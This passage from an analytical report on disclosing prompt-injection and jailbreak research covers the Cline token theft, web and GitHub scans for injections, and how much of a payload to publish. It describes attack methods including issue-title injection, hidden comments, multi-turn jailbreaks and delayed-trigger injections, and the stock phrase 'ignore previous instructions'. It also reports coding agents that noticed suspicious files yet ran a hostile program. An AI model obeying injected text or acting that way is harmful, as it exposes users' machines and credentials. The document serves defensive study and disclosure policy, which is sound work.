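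But the exposed test copy was also a disclosure, though an accidental one. While Khan kept his report private, a working payload sat on a public page where anyone could read it. Deleting such a page later gives little protection, because GH Archive may have kept the text. Bargury recovered the attacker's issue from that archive, and an attacker could recover a researcher's the same way. A finder should test in a private repository from the start and check that any second account used for testing is also private.

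The role of the cache tool is less certain. Khan wrote that the intruder may have used it, and the failures are consistent with that. He had published the tool as part of research on ordinary software flaws, before he found anything wrong at Cline. A finder who thinks only about when to release the payload can therefore miss other published material that makes the payload more useful to an attacker.

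The blog post did not contribute to the theft. It ended the exposure after 39 days of unanswered messages, well before the usual 90-day deadline. Waiting longer would have protected nobody, because an attacker had known about the flaw since January. Khan's monitoring is worth copying because it can reveal signs that someone is already using a flaw, in which case secrecy has lost most of its value and users need a warning quickly.

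The post may have encouraged the thief to use the surviving token, since it showed that Cline would soon replace its tokens, but there is no direct evidence of the thief's motive. Cline could have prevented the release by replacing the tokens properly, and it had a second chance to do so when Khan passed on the anonymous message. The surest check would have been to try each old token and confirm that npm refused it.

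### Reuse by a search tool and by other researchers

An AI system can also reuse a published attack without anyone deciding to copy it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts working prompts, had left jailbreak text online, and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba later fetched and followed it. The jailbreak reached the model the way an indirect injection does. Taking the page down stops this kind of reuse, but not reuse of text that a model has learned in training. The episode was one jailbreaker's demonstration, so it is evidence that such reuse can happen, but not that it is common.

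Security companies have started to guard against this. *Fooling AI Agents*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, opens with advice not to give the page to an AI agent. It also includes an instruction for any agent that reads the page anyway to treat the examples as educational. That instruction works only if the agent obeys text it finds on a web page, which is the weakness the article describes.

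The Grok 4 jailbreak reused techniques instead of fixed text. xAI released the model on July 9, 2025, and two days later the security company NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak that combined Echo Chamber, which it had described the month before, with Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2024. Both methods lead a model toward a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. The combination worked in about two-thirds of attempts at one harmful request and 30 per cent of attempts at another.

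Both methods were published before Grok 4 existed, so a description of a technique can stay useful after the models in the original paper have gone out of use. But the people who reused the methods were professionals who had invented one of them, so the case is weak evidence that a stranger could have done the same from the published descriptions.

### What scans of the web have found

If attackers routinely copied researchers' payloads, those payloads should appear on live websites. Google looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, then used the Gemini model to judge whether each passage was a real attempt or part of an article about the subject. People reviewed the results.

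Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave this figure without a count, so the rise could be from a very small base. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers hadn't yet turned that research into large-scale attacks.

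That finding is reassuring about ordinary websites in early 2026, but it covers little else. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also can't contain private emails, which would carry an attack like the one on the office manager's assistant. A search for popular phrases may miss advanced payloads, since skilled attackers have good reason to avoid those phrases.

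Unit 42 found more ambitious attempts, perhaps because its data came from a security company's monitoring of the web. It counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording payloads. One scam page carried 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI system approve its advertisement. The methods were labelled layer by layer in the page's code, which suggests that somebody was working through a list of known tricks. Most of the wording was familiar too. For example, some payloads claimed to have switched on a "developer mode", as jailbreaks have done for years. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

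Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes live payloads that the security company Forcepoint found. One is an instruction for an agent with payment powers to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others seem much less serious, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but people could also have copied the wording from one another or from a public post. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

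One of Forcepoint's examples may copy published text word for word. It contains a string that Sewani interprets as imitating a secret Anthropic control code. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a string of the same name, which programmers can use to test how their software handles a refusal. If the site's owner took the string from there, they copied a vendor's documentation rather than a researcher's attack.

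#### Larger scans in 2026

The biggest web study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), appeared in April. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and two services that index internet-connected machines. The search confirmed 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them.

Much of that concentration comes from single sites repeating themselves rather than from mass copying. Of the ten templates on the most pages, four appeared on only one host each. Only two had spread widely, to 1,018 and 373 hosts, and both were nuisance instructions that told a model to return a fixed phrase or random numbers. The search method also favoured repetition, because the team looked for 3,963 phrases drawn from known attacks and their variations and would have missed a new attack in unfamiliar words.

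These injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest rate of compliance was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the model also received the page's structure. Khan's payload worked in every test he ran on his copy of Cline's project. This difference helps to explain why an attacker would copy a targeted payload even though many others are available on the web.

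In November, Nakibly and Babo (2026) published *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a similar study of GitHub. They examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that a project's own maintainers run, like the one at Cline. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first.

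Hidden text addressed to AI became about twice as common on GitHub between June and September 2026, but attacks did not double. Two-thirds of what the study found was notes that projects had left for their own agents. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model obeyed 19 per cent of them. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

Their scan covers January 2026, but it would have missed the Cline attack because it looked only for hidden text. The attacker put the payload in plain view, in an issue's title.

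| Scan | What it searched | What it found | Signs of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages | 32% more malicious injections in three months | Little use of data-theft prompts published in 2025 |
| Unit 42 | A security company's monitoring data | 22 techniques | Mostly familiar wording |
| Forcepoint | Live sites containing known phrases | 10 payloads | Shared templates |
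| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of machines | 15,387 injections | 54 templates cover 95%, many on a single site |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | 43 attacks in issues and pull requests | A fifth tailored to the target |

Published research also causes false alarms in the scans. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for keywords, and 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, including 29 vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted payloads and 12 tests of security tools. Google and Forcepoint had the same problem. A scanner that discards such pages can also miss an attack that copies their text, unless it checks where the text appears and whom it addresses.

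### What would show that publication enabled an attack

Publication may not have contributed to an attack that follows it. The attacker may have found the flaw independently, or learned of it from an earlier leak, as in the Cline case. To show that publication enabled the attack, an investigator needs evidence that the attacker copied the published material and would not have succeeded without it.

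#### Whether the attacker copied

The best evidence of copying is an arbitrary detail that two people would be unlikely to choose independently, such as the package name in the Cline attack. A stock phrase like "ignore previous instructions" is useless as evidence. A finder can make copying easier to trace by using one invented name in the report to the vendor, another in the test environment and a third in the published version. If one of those names appears in an attack, it shows which version the text came from. The method fails if the attacker rewrites the payload, so the absence of a match would mean little.

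*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured copying across a large group of players in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players used language models to guard virtual bank accounts and tried to break into one another's. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their own account. For each attack a player received, the researchers picked, for comparison, similar texts that other players were sending at the same time but that the player had never received.

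Within a week, players reused 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with only 0.03 per cent of the matched texts. After adjustments, receiving a successful attack raised the chance of using it by 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points. Players reused failed attacks much less often, even when the model's reply looked like a success. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others, and little came from newcomers. Similarly, the person who attacked Cline had tried to break into another project the day before.

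The same records helped defenders. Among the players who returned within a week of a break-in, 78 per cent changed their defences, and the success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

These figures probably don't apply directly to real attacks. The game rewarded attacking and carried no legal risk. The data are from 2023 and early 2024, when the models were much weaker. Each attack also came with proof that it worked against a similar target, which a blog post may not provide.

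#### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

Chen and colleagues found that 23.2 per cent of the successful hijacks they analysed used texts the players had previously received. Some of those players could surely have written their own, but the comparison isolates the copying of a particular text and can't show whether the same player would have broken into the same account with different words.

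In the Cline case, too, it is unclear whether someone would have found the vulnerability independently in the 12 days between the attack and the fix. The attacker almost certainly copied the researcher's attack, but was already hunting for flaws in GitHub workflows, and the security company Aikido had publicly described the type of mistake that Cline made.

A rough calculation shows how little one case can settle. The workflow had been open for 38 days when the attack came, and only Khan is known to have found the flaw independently in that time. If discoveries arrive at a steady average rate of one every 38 days, the chance of at least one more in 12 days is

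1 − e^(−12/38) ≈ 27 per cent.

But with only one discovery, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate puts the chance anywhere from about 1 to 83 per cent. Discovery also doesn't always lead to an attack, since Khan reported the flaw. On the other hand, others may have found it and told no one. So the attack might not have happened without the public test copy, or the copy may only have brought it forward.

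More cases would narrow the range if each had something to compare it with. An investigator could take similar flaws that researchers published on different dates and count attacks on each one before and after publication. Attacks on the flaws that were still secret at the time would provide a baseline. If attacks rose only on the published flaws and shared arbitrary details with the published text, independent discovery would be an unlikely explanation. Decoy agents could improve the count by recording failed attempts, which most victims never notice.

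The available evidence doesn't show whether someone copied a researcher's attack in July 2026. That person opened an issue in Google's project for its Gemini coding agent, with hidden instructions telling an agent to expose a credential. Three months earlier, Aonan Guan had published his attacks on GitHub agents, including one of Google's. The timing and target are consistent with copying. But the writer of the July instructions named the agent's actual tool, so they had studied the project, and similar attacks were public well before Guan's.

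Nakibly and Babo have released all their findings, which go back to August 2025, so others can check whether attacks of this type increased after Guan published in April. The answer may not be clear, because the study found only 43 attacks in more than a year and a small change could be due to chance. The study also recorded every new issue and pull request from June 2026 on but relied on an incomplete archive for earlier months, so an apparent rise after April could come partly from better counting.

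Any such comparison should also count the attacks that publication prevents. Khan's post led Cline to fix the vulnerability within half an hour, after more than five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing. Nobody can know how many other people would have exploited it if he had kept waiting.

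## Choosing how much of an attack to publish

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide how much of the attack to publish, as well as when. Cline fixed its vulnerability half an hour after Khan published his post, but a much vaguer post might have worked just as well, since Cline already had his full report. The table lists the usual options from least to most revealing, and each normally includes the ones above it.

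| What the finder publishes | What another researcher can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Whether the counts support the conclusions | A list of weak products or models |
| The class of technique | Whether the idea works at all, using their own text | A direction to try |
| A redacted template | Whether the structure works once they fill the gaps | Most of the design |
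| The exact payload | Whether this text works on the stated version | Text to paste into an attack |
| Runnable code or a full dataset | The whole experiment, including the scoring | Many attacks at once, and often a way to make more |

The newsletter that made an assistant hide the office manager's contract reminder could be published at five levels of detail. The aggregate result would be that an email made an assistant hide a message in 15 of 20 trials. Naming the class of technique would add that the email contained a passage disguised as an instruction to the assistant. A redacted template would show the whole newsletter with that passage replaced by a label, such as "false claim of authority". The exact payload would be the newsletter itself. The code might be a script that writes new newsletters, sends them to a test mailbox and counts the successes.

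Even aggregate results can help an attacker, who can use a table of success rates to pick a target. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn that findings meant for developers can also point adversaries to vulnerable systems and effective kinds of attack. Publishing the exact text of a payload is less useful to researchers if the vendor has since replaced the model. They can run the payload, but if it fails, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong.

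### What three papers held back

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The paper withholds the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the vendors, because the prompts relied on well-known framings, such as academic research, and exposed no new flaw.

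However, he listed the attacker among the material he was releasing. It is a 70-billion-parameter model that he trained to write attacks without refusing, after GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of such requests. Anyone with that model and the hardware to run it can produce new attacks, so withholding four prompts protects very little. Withholding them also stops outsiders from rerunning the four successes, which matters because he ran only one conversation for each goal and model.

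The decision not to tell the vendors is also hard to defend. The technique was already well known, so there was little to keep secret and good reason to skip the embargo. But emailing the exact prompts to the vendors would have taken little effort and let them test their defences without any risk to the public.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, handled a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 differently, giving OpenAI the full technical details and templates before publishing. (They work for the security company Adversa AI, which is separate from Owiredu-Ashley's project despite the name.) The public paper contains the templates without the harmful examples, and shortened samples of the model's answers. Researchers with a legitimate purpose can ask for the full answers.

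The attack worked in 24 per cent of attempts on 20 harmful requests, while asking directly never worked. Polyakov and Kuznetsov argue that hiding the method would have achieved little, because anyone with ordinary access to the model can write such a prompt.

They redacted the harmful content but left the mechanism in place. They also published experiments showing which features of the template mattered, including one that, when varied, produced success rates that ranged from 6 to 76 per cent. An attacker may learn more from that comparison than from a single working prompt, because it shows how to improve a weak one. But a developer who wants to train a model against the whole pattern needs the same information. Six of the ten OpenAI models they tested resisted every attempt, so an effective defence probably existed already.

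Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injections that stay inactive until a later event, such as the user saying thanks. In 30 trials on each of nine commercial agents, these attacks succeeded between 43 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with at most 3 per cent for a plain instruction. The team is withholding its dataset, the program that generates the attacks and all product-specific details from the public until it has notified every affected vendor and given each a standard period to respond.

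The timing of the preprint weakens that policy. The team released it while still notifying vendors, and the abstract names all nine products, so a vendor could have learned of the problem at the same time as an attacker. The preprint also includes two complete generic examples and samples of the components the team uses to build its attacks. It contains no working payload for a named product, but it gives readers the technique, something close to a template, and a list of products to try it on. The team could have finished notifying vendors before publishing or left the products unnamed.

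The same paper has good evidence that a full dataset can help defenders. Existing detectors missed many of the delayed attacks because their developers had never trained them on such attacks. Without a detector, the attacks succeeded in 34.3 per cent of live tests. After the team retrained two existing detectors on its data, the rate fell to about 8 per cent. The team's own detector lowered it to 3.0 per cent, but the team didn't test it against attackers who reword their text to avoid detection. Makers of detectors could get most of this benefit from a private copy of the data.

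### What AI Now published in "Friendly Fire"

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published much more of its attack. Its brief "Friendly Fire" appeared on July 8, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* identifies the researchers as Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov. They attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while these were doing defensive work.

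In the demonstration, a user asks the agent to test the security of an outside software library. The researchers had altered a copy of a real library so that a hostile program looked like part of its normal security checks. The agent read the documentation, judged the program safe and ran it, which let the attacker run code on the user's machine. The user didn't have to approve anything, because both agents were in a mode where a classifier decides which commands need permission.

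Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs the Claude models detected that the added files didn't belong to the original library or didn't match each other, but ran the program anyway. The researchers report repeated successes without giving a success rate, so the brief shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

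The public repository contains the files and instructions needed to reproduce the attack, with a harmless program in place of the hostile one. AI laboratories and researchers can request the original. AI Now left out anything that would help people automate the attack or aim it at other systems, and the demonstration stops once the program has run.

Leaving out the malware protects people who download the demonstration out of curiosity. It does less to stop a capable attacker, who can supply ordinary malware and copy the published text that fools the agent. On the scale above, AI Now published both the exact payload and most of the runnable attack.

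AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack and offered to help verify the findings, even though it considered the attack outside the scope of their security disclosure policies. It doesn't say when it contacted them, and it reports no reply or fix. But OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which had opened in March, covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent, so AI Now may have been referring only to the companies' separate policies for security flaws.

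The researchers put speed first so that affected users could protect themselves. They also doubt that anyone can fix the weakness inside the model. Their main advice is to keep agents that can run code away from untrusted material. Users could have followed that advice with a list of the affected tools and modes, without seeing the files.

The files mattered more to people who doubted the result and to companies that wanted to test their own set-ups. AI Now was also arguing against a rapid rollout of AI agents for cyber defence, and a public demonstration is harder to dismiss as theoretical. Schneier gave the same reason for full disclosure of ordinary software flaws.

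| Source | Most revealing public material | Held back | Vendors told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | An attack-writing model and test code | Successful prompts, two goals | None |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Redacted templates | Harmful examples, full answers | OpenAI, before publication |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Generic examples and sentence patterns | Dataset, generator, product details | Still in progress at publication |
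| AI Now Institute | Working files with a harmless program | The hostile program | Anthropic and OpenAI |

In these four cases, how much was withheld corresponds only loosely to how dangerous the attack is. AI Now published the text of an attack that can take over a stranger's computer, while Owiredu-Ashley withheld the text of familiar jailbreaks, which mostly produce forbidden answers for the person asking.

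### Release on request

All four offer at least some of the withheld material on request. This is a good compromise in principle, since a researcher can check the result without the payload becoming public, but someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. Szczepaniak and colleagues promise access to "vetted researchers", and Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of his two hidden goals to "verified AI safety researchers", but neither explains what evidence an applicant should provide.

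A university address is easy to check but poor evidence of good intentions, and requiring one excludes many people who do this work. Owiredu-Ashley describes himself as an independent researcher without institutional funding, so a strict affiliation rule might have denied him access to other researchers' data. A rule based on earlier publications would favour established teams. Judging each request by instinct is quick, but it probably favours people the author already knows.

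Every extra recipient also adds a chance of a leak. If each of 30 recipients had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the material (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 45 per cent. A finder might put a different invented name in each copy. This would help identify the source of a leak but wouldn't undo it.

A finder can make the offer more useful by publishing its terms along with the paper. They should cover:

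- who qualifies and what proof they need, with a route for people who have no institution, such as a reference from a known researcher
- what the applicant will receive, and whether a smaller sample would answer their question
- what they must promise about storage, sharing and testing on other people's systems
- who decides, and by when
- when the restriction ends, for example on a fixed date or once the affected version is out of use.

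The last item keeps the result checkable in the long run, because an offer by email lasts only as long as somebody answers.

Maple and colleagues suggest further ways to let others check a claim without a public release, including confidential appendices, secure evidence stores and third-party review. A reviewer who watches the attack run and confirms the count may not need to keep a copy of the attack.

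### Whether attackers can rebuild what a paper leaves out

Withholding part of an attack only helps if attackers can't easily reconstruct it. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Jailbreak Foundry* by building a system in which AI agents turn a published jailbreak paper into a working program.

1. A planning agent reads the paper and lists the steps, settings and prompt templates. If the original researchers released code, it reads that too.
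2. A coding agent writes the program and tests that it runs.
3. An auditing agent compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back corrections, for a limited number of rounds.
4. The system runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's, including the same target model, and compares the success rates.
5. If the new rate is more than 10 percentage points too low, another agent gets one chance to find and repair the fault.

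The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, with individual results ranging from 16 points too low to 20 too high. Because overshoots and undershoots cancel out, the average signed difference was only +0.26 points. An attacker would rarely care about a 5.7-point gap.

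The original researchers had released usable code for 22 of the attacks, but the system had only the paper for the other eight. Comparing the two groups' average results gives a rough idea of how much the missing code mattered.

| Material available | Attacks | Average gap from the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | 22 | 2.0 points above |
| Paper only | 8 | 4.5 points below |

The least successful of the eight attacks rebuilt from text alone still worked 75 per cent of the time against its target. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in scoring, because people judged three of the eight original results, while Fang and colleagues used a model.

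The team also rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent from the paper alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, compared with 77.0 per cent in the original papers. The gap probably overstates how much code usually helps, because the team chose some of the five attacks for their unusually large gains. The code added about 5 percentage points for two simple attacks, but 48.6 for one that used a long series of automated steps. Withholding code is therefore a weak safeguard against simple template attacks, but a better one against attacks that depend on complex automation.

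These results don't directly test redaction, because many jailbreak papers print their templates in full and the planning agent copied them word for word. They show what happens when researchers publish the method, and often the text, but no code. An attacker who had only a description would have to invent the wording, and small differences in wording can matter. The attacks were all jailbreaks. An injection against an agent also has to fit the agent's tools, which might make it harder to rebuild from a paper.

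Fang and colleagues used commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that newer ones have since replaced. The newer models could probably do the work better, if their safeguards allowed it. The team released its code and acknowledges that the system makes known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale.

Old attacks can also work on newer models. When the team ran all 30 attacks against GPT-5.1, which was newer than most of the models in the original papers, the average success rate was 29.5 per cent. Six attacks never worked, but the best one worked 94 per cent of the time. A finder shouldn't assume a payload will be harmless once the vendor retires the model it was written for.

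A finder can test a redaction before publishing by giving the draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the payload. The colleague gets a capable AI model, a private copy of the target, and an afternoon to rebuild the attack. If they succeed quickly, the redaction protects little. If several people fail, the redaction will probably slow attackers down, at least those with similar skill and patience.

### Why MLCommons couldn't match some published results

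MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, also rebuilt published jailbreaks but sometimes couldn't match the published success rates. Maple and colleagues attribute this to causes other than missing prompts, so the result does not necessarily contradict Jailbreak Foundry, though it seems to at first.

Researchers define a successful attack differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, others require a real attempt at the request, and the strictest require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 40, gives vague replies to 20, makes a poor attempt at 25 and provides usable help with 15. The attack's success rate is 60, 40 or 15 per cent, depending on the definition. Even researchers who agree on the definition may judge the answers by different methods.

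Some of the attacks were also several years old, and newer models may resist them better. Others had been tuned for one model and transferred poorly to the benchmark's eight. Fang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by copying each paper's original conditions, whereas MLCommons tested every attack on the same new models and by the same standard. The MLCommons failures are therefore not evidence that leaving text out of a paper stops attackers.

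They are more useful as a guide to what a redacted paper should contain. A finder can withhold the payload and still publish the exact model version, the test dates, the settings, the number of trials, every success and failure, and a definition of success with borderline examples. These details are of almost no use to an attacker, and they would remove several causes of the confusion that MLCommons encountered.

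MLCommons publishes its jailbreak test results but withholds the names of the specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code. Across the eight models it tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. The public can see an overall grade for each model, and results by type of harm and type of attack for all the models combined. MLCommons keeps complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks.

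The team withheld the attacks, although every one came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. It had tried many versions of each attack and selected those that worked best on three test models. Publishing that selection would save an attacker the same work. It would also let developers train their models on the test, which would improve the models' scores without necessarily making them safer.

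The team even withheld aggregate results showing how each model performed on each type of harm, partly because its automated judge still made too many mistakes to support reliable margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them once it can measure the error. If the published results were inaccurate, those organisations could pursue the wrong product, and attackers would still have access to the results.

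### Comparing exact text with a description

A rough calculation can help with the hardest choice, which is whether to add the exact payload to a description that will be public anyway. It needs four estimates:

- H, the number of extra successful attacks if attackers have the exact text
- a, the chance that they would get equally good text anyway, by rebuilding it from the description, finding it independently or obtaining a leaked copy
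- B, the number of attacks that defenders could prevent if they had the exact text
- d, the share of that benefit they would get anyway, because the finder shares the text privately.

Publishing the exact text then causes (1 − a) × H extra attacks and prevents (1 − d) × B attacks. The finder should publish it if doing so would prevent clearly more attacks than it would cause.

The office manager's assistant had an application flaw that let a hostile email send private text to an attacker through an image address. The maker has fixed it in a new version, but 300 of 10,000 installations haven't updated. Attackers with the exact email would succeed against a tenth of those, or 30. Even without it, most attackers could work out the attack by comparing the two versions of the software. Publishing the email would let makers of other assistants check for the same mistake.

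The other finding is a pattern for writing prompt injections into newsletters, and it works on three assistants. None of the assistants' makers can fully fix it, and it exposes far more people than the first finding. The exact text would help train detectors, but the finder can send it privately to the detectors' developers. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Fixed application flaw | Unfixed general technique |
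|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks if attackers have the text (H) | 30 | 1,000 |
| Chance they get it anyway (a) | 80% | 60% |
| **Attacks caused by publishing it** | **6** | **400** |
| Attacks defenders could prevent with it (B) | 40 | 300 |
| Share of that benefit available privately (d) | 50% | 70% |
| **Attacks prevented by publishing it** | **20** | **90** |

Based on these numbers, the finder should publish the exact email for the fixed flaw. For the newsletter pattern, they should publish the description and the success rates, and send the text to the three makers and to detector developers.

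The estimates are uncertain, but publishing the fixed flaw remains the better choice as long as attackers have more than a 33 per cent chance of getting the text anyway. Publishing the newsletter pattern is better only if that chance exceeds 91 per cent. A rebuilding test gives only a rough estimate of this chance. Even nine successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 60 per cent, and few attackers may bother to rebuild an attack, since people use text they have already received far more often than similar text they haven't.

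Timing can reverse the result for the fixed flaw. If 4,000 installations were still out of date on the day of the fix, the exact text would make 400 attacks possible instead of 30. Publishing it that day would cause 80 extra attacks and prevent 20. With the other numbers unchanged, the finder should wait until fewer than 1,000 installations are out of date. Microsoft requires bounty recipients to hold back detailed exploit code for 30 days after a fix, which serves a similar purpose.

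A finder who first sends the exact text to the right people loses much less by keeping it out of the public paper. If the finder of the newsletter pattern told nobody privately, as Owiredu-Ashley did with his jailbreaks, publishing the text would prevent 300 attacks instead of 90. That is still fewer than the 400 it would cause, but a modest error in these estimates could close the gap.

The calculation treats all attacks as equally bad, which is reasonable for missed contracts but not for rare disasters. MLCommons judges each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow, because nobody can take back what they have published. Withholding is easier to reverse, so when the two totals are close, the finder should withhold the exact text and announce a date for reconsidering the decision.

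## Keeping payloads out of training data

A finder who publishes a payload's exact text can't control which models later train on it. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can have two opposite effects. The model may learn to reject that particular text, which spoils the payload as a test because the model will do better on it without becoming safer against new attacks. Or the model may learn to do what the text says, which would make future models more vulnerable. There is fairly good evidence of the first effect in some models, but most of the evidence for the second comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately planted harmful text.

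### How a payload gets into training data

The most obvious way for payloads to enter training data is through web crawls. Developers first train a language model to predict text from huge collections of public pages, a stage called pretraining, and those pages can include blog posts that quote payloads. In *Gate AI*, a report on their own attack detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) write that popular public sets of injections "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of modern detectors built on language models. They didn't measure this, but it is a reasonable assumption because anyone can download the files.

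Payloads also enter training data through fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Makers of guard models collect published attacks for this purpose. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard trained on 464,092 examples. In 19,398 of them, harmful requests were placed inside jailbreak templates from testing tools, such as PyRIT and garak, and from the team's own collection. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard trained partly on jailbreaks posted online.

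Such material makes guards better. When Neves and colleagues removed sources whose licences were too restrictive, their guard's F1 score fell by about 0.16, and longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. F1 combines the share of attacks a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Oblakov and colleagues also leave out data with no stated licence. A finder who wants guard makers to use a payload should therefore publish it under a licence that allows commercial use. Otherwise, careful guard makers may skip it even though web crawlers still collect it.

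Text that a search tool fetches while a model is running is a separate problem, since it doesn't depend on training.

### Reports pasted into AI services during an embargo

A payload can also leak into training data before anyone publishes it. On April 28, 2026, the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley raised this worry on the oss-security mailing list. Maintainers were using AI tools to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. Some AI companies train on what their users type, so Stanley feared that other users of the same service might learn of the flaws early. He thought nobody should use AI to write patches or advisories during an embargo. He was also tempted to stop keeping embargoes for flaws that researchers had found with AI, because he assumed others could easily find them too.

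Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that embargoes on the list last at most 14 days, far less than the time needed to train a new model. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. He was more worried about AI tools with weak security, and quoted Cursor's statement that its coding agent could read files without asking for confirmation.

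His argument is convincing for ordinary software flaws with short embargoes, but less so for prompt injection. Aonan Guan's attack on GitHub agents stayed private for at least 166 days after he first reported it, and a finder might withhold a payload for years if nobody can fix the underlying weakness. A company could also fine-tune an existing model on recent conversations, which takes less time than training a new one. But the report would leak only if the model reproduced it for someone else, which is unlikely for a text that appeared only once in its training data.

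Dahlman notes that most AI companies collect training data from non-business users by default. A finder who wants AI help with a report should opt out and replace the payload with a label before pasting in the text. An assistant doesn't need the working payload to improve the prose, and it might follow the payload's instructions.

### Guard models that do worse on new attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points.

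These drops are hard to compare because the two sets have different proportions of attacks and harmless prompts. The public set had 800 attacks and 500 harmless conversations, while the new set had 135 attacks and ten harmless prompts. A guard that lets nearly everything through is right mainly about harmless conversations, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it had never seen the prompts in either set before.

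The next table makes a rough correction using Young's other figures. It gives the estimated number of attacks each guard caught, assuming the guard handled the ten harmless new prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general.

| Guard | Drop in accuracy on all prompts | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Drop on attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
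| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% | 3 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

Qwen3Guard's drop is clearly real. Even if it misjudged all ten harmless prompts, the drop on attacks would still be about 53 points. Most of LlamaGuard's apparent drop comes from the two sets' different mixtures of attacks and harmless prompts. It missed nearly four-fifths of the attacks in both sets, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

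Neves and colleagues found a similar gap. GuardNet had an F1 score of 0.92 on the team's own 50 test items and 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Another guard, protectai-v2, fell from 1.000 to 0.000 on the same two tests. The team takes this as evidence of memorisation. A language model wrote the 50 items, and the team acknowledges that the model may have reproduced known attacks, so a test that looks new can still contain old payloads.

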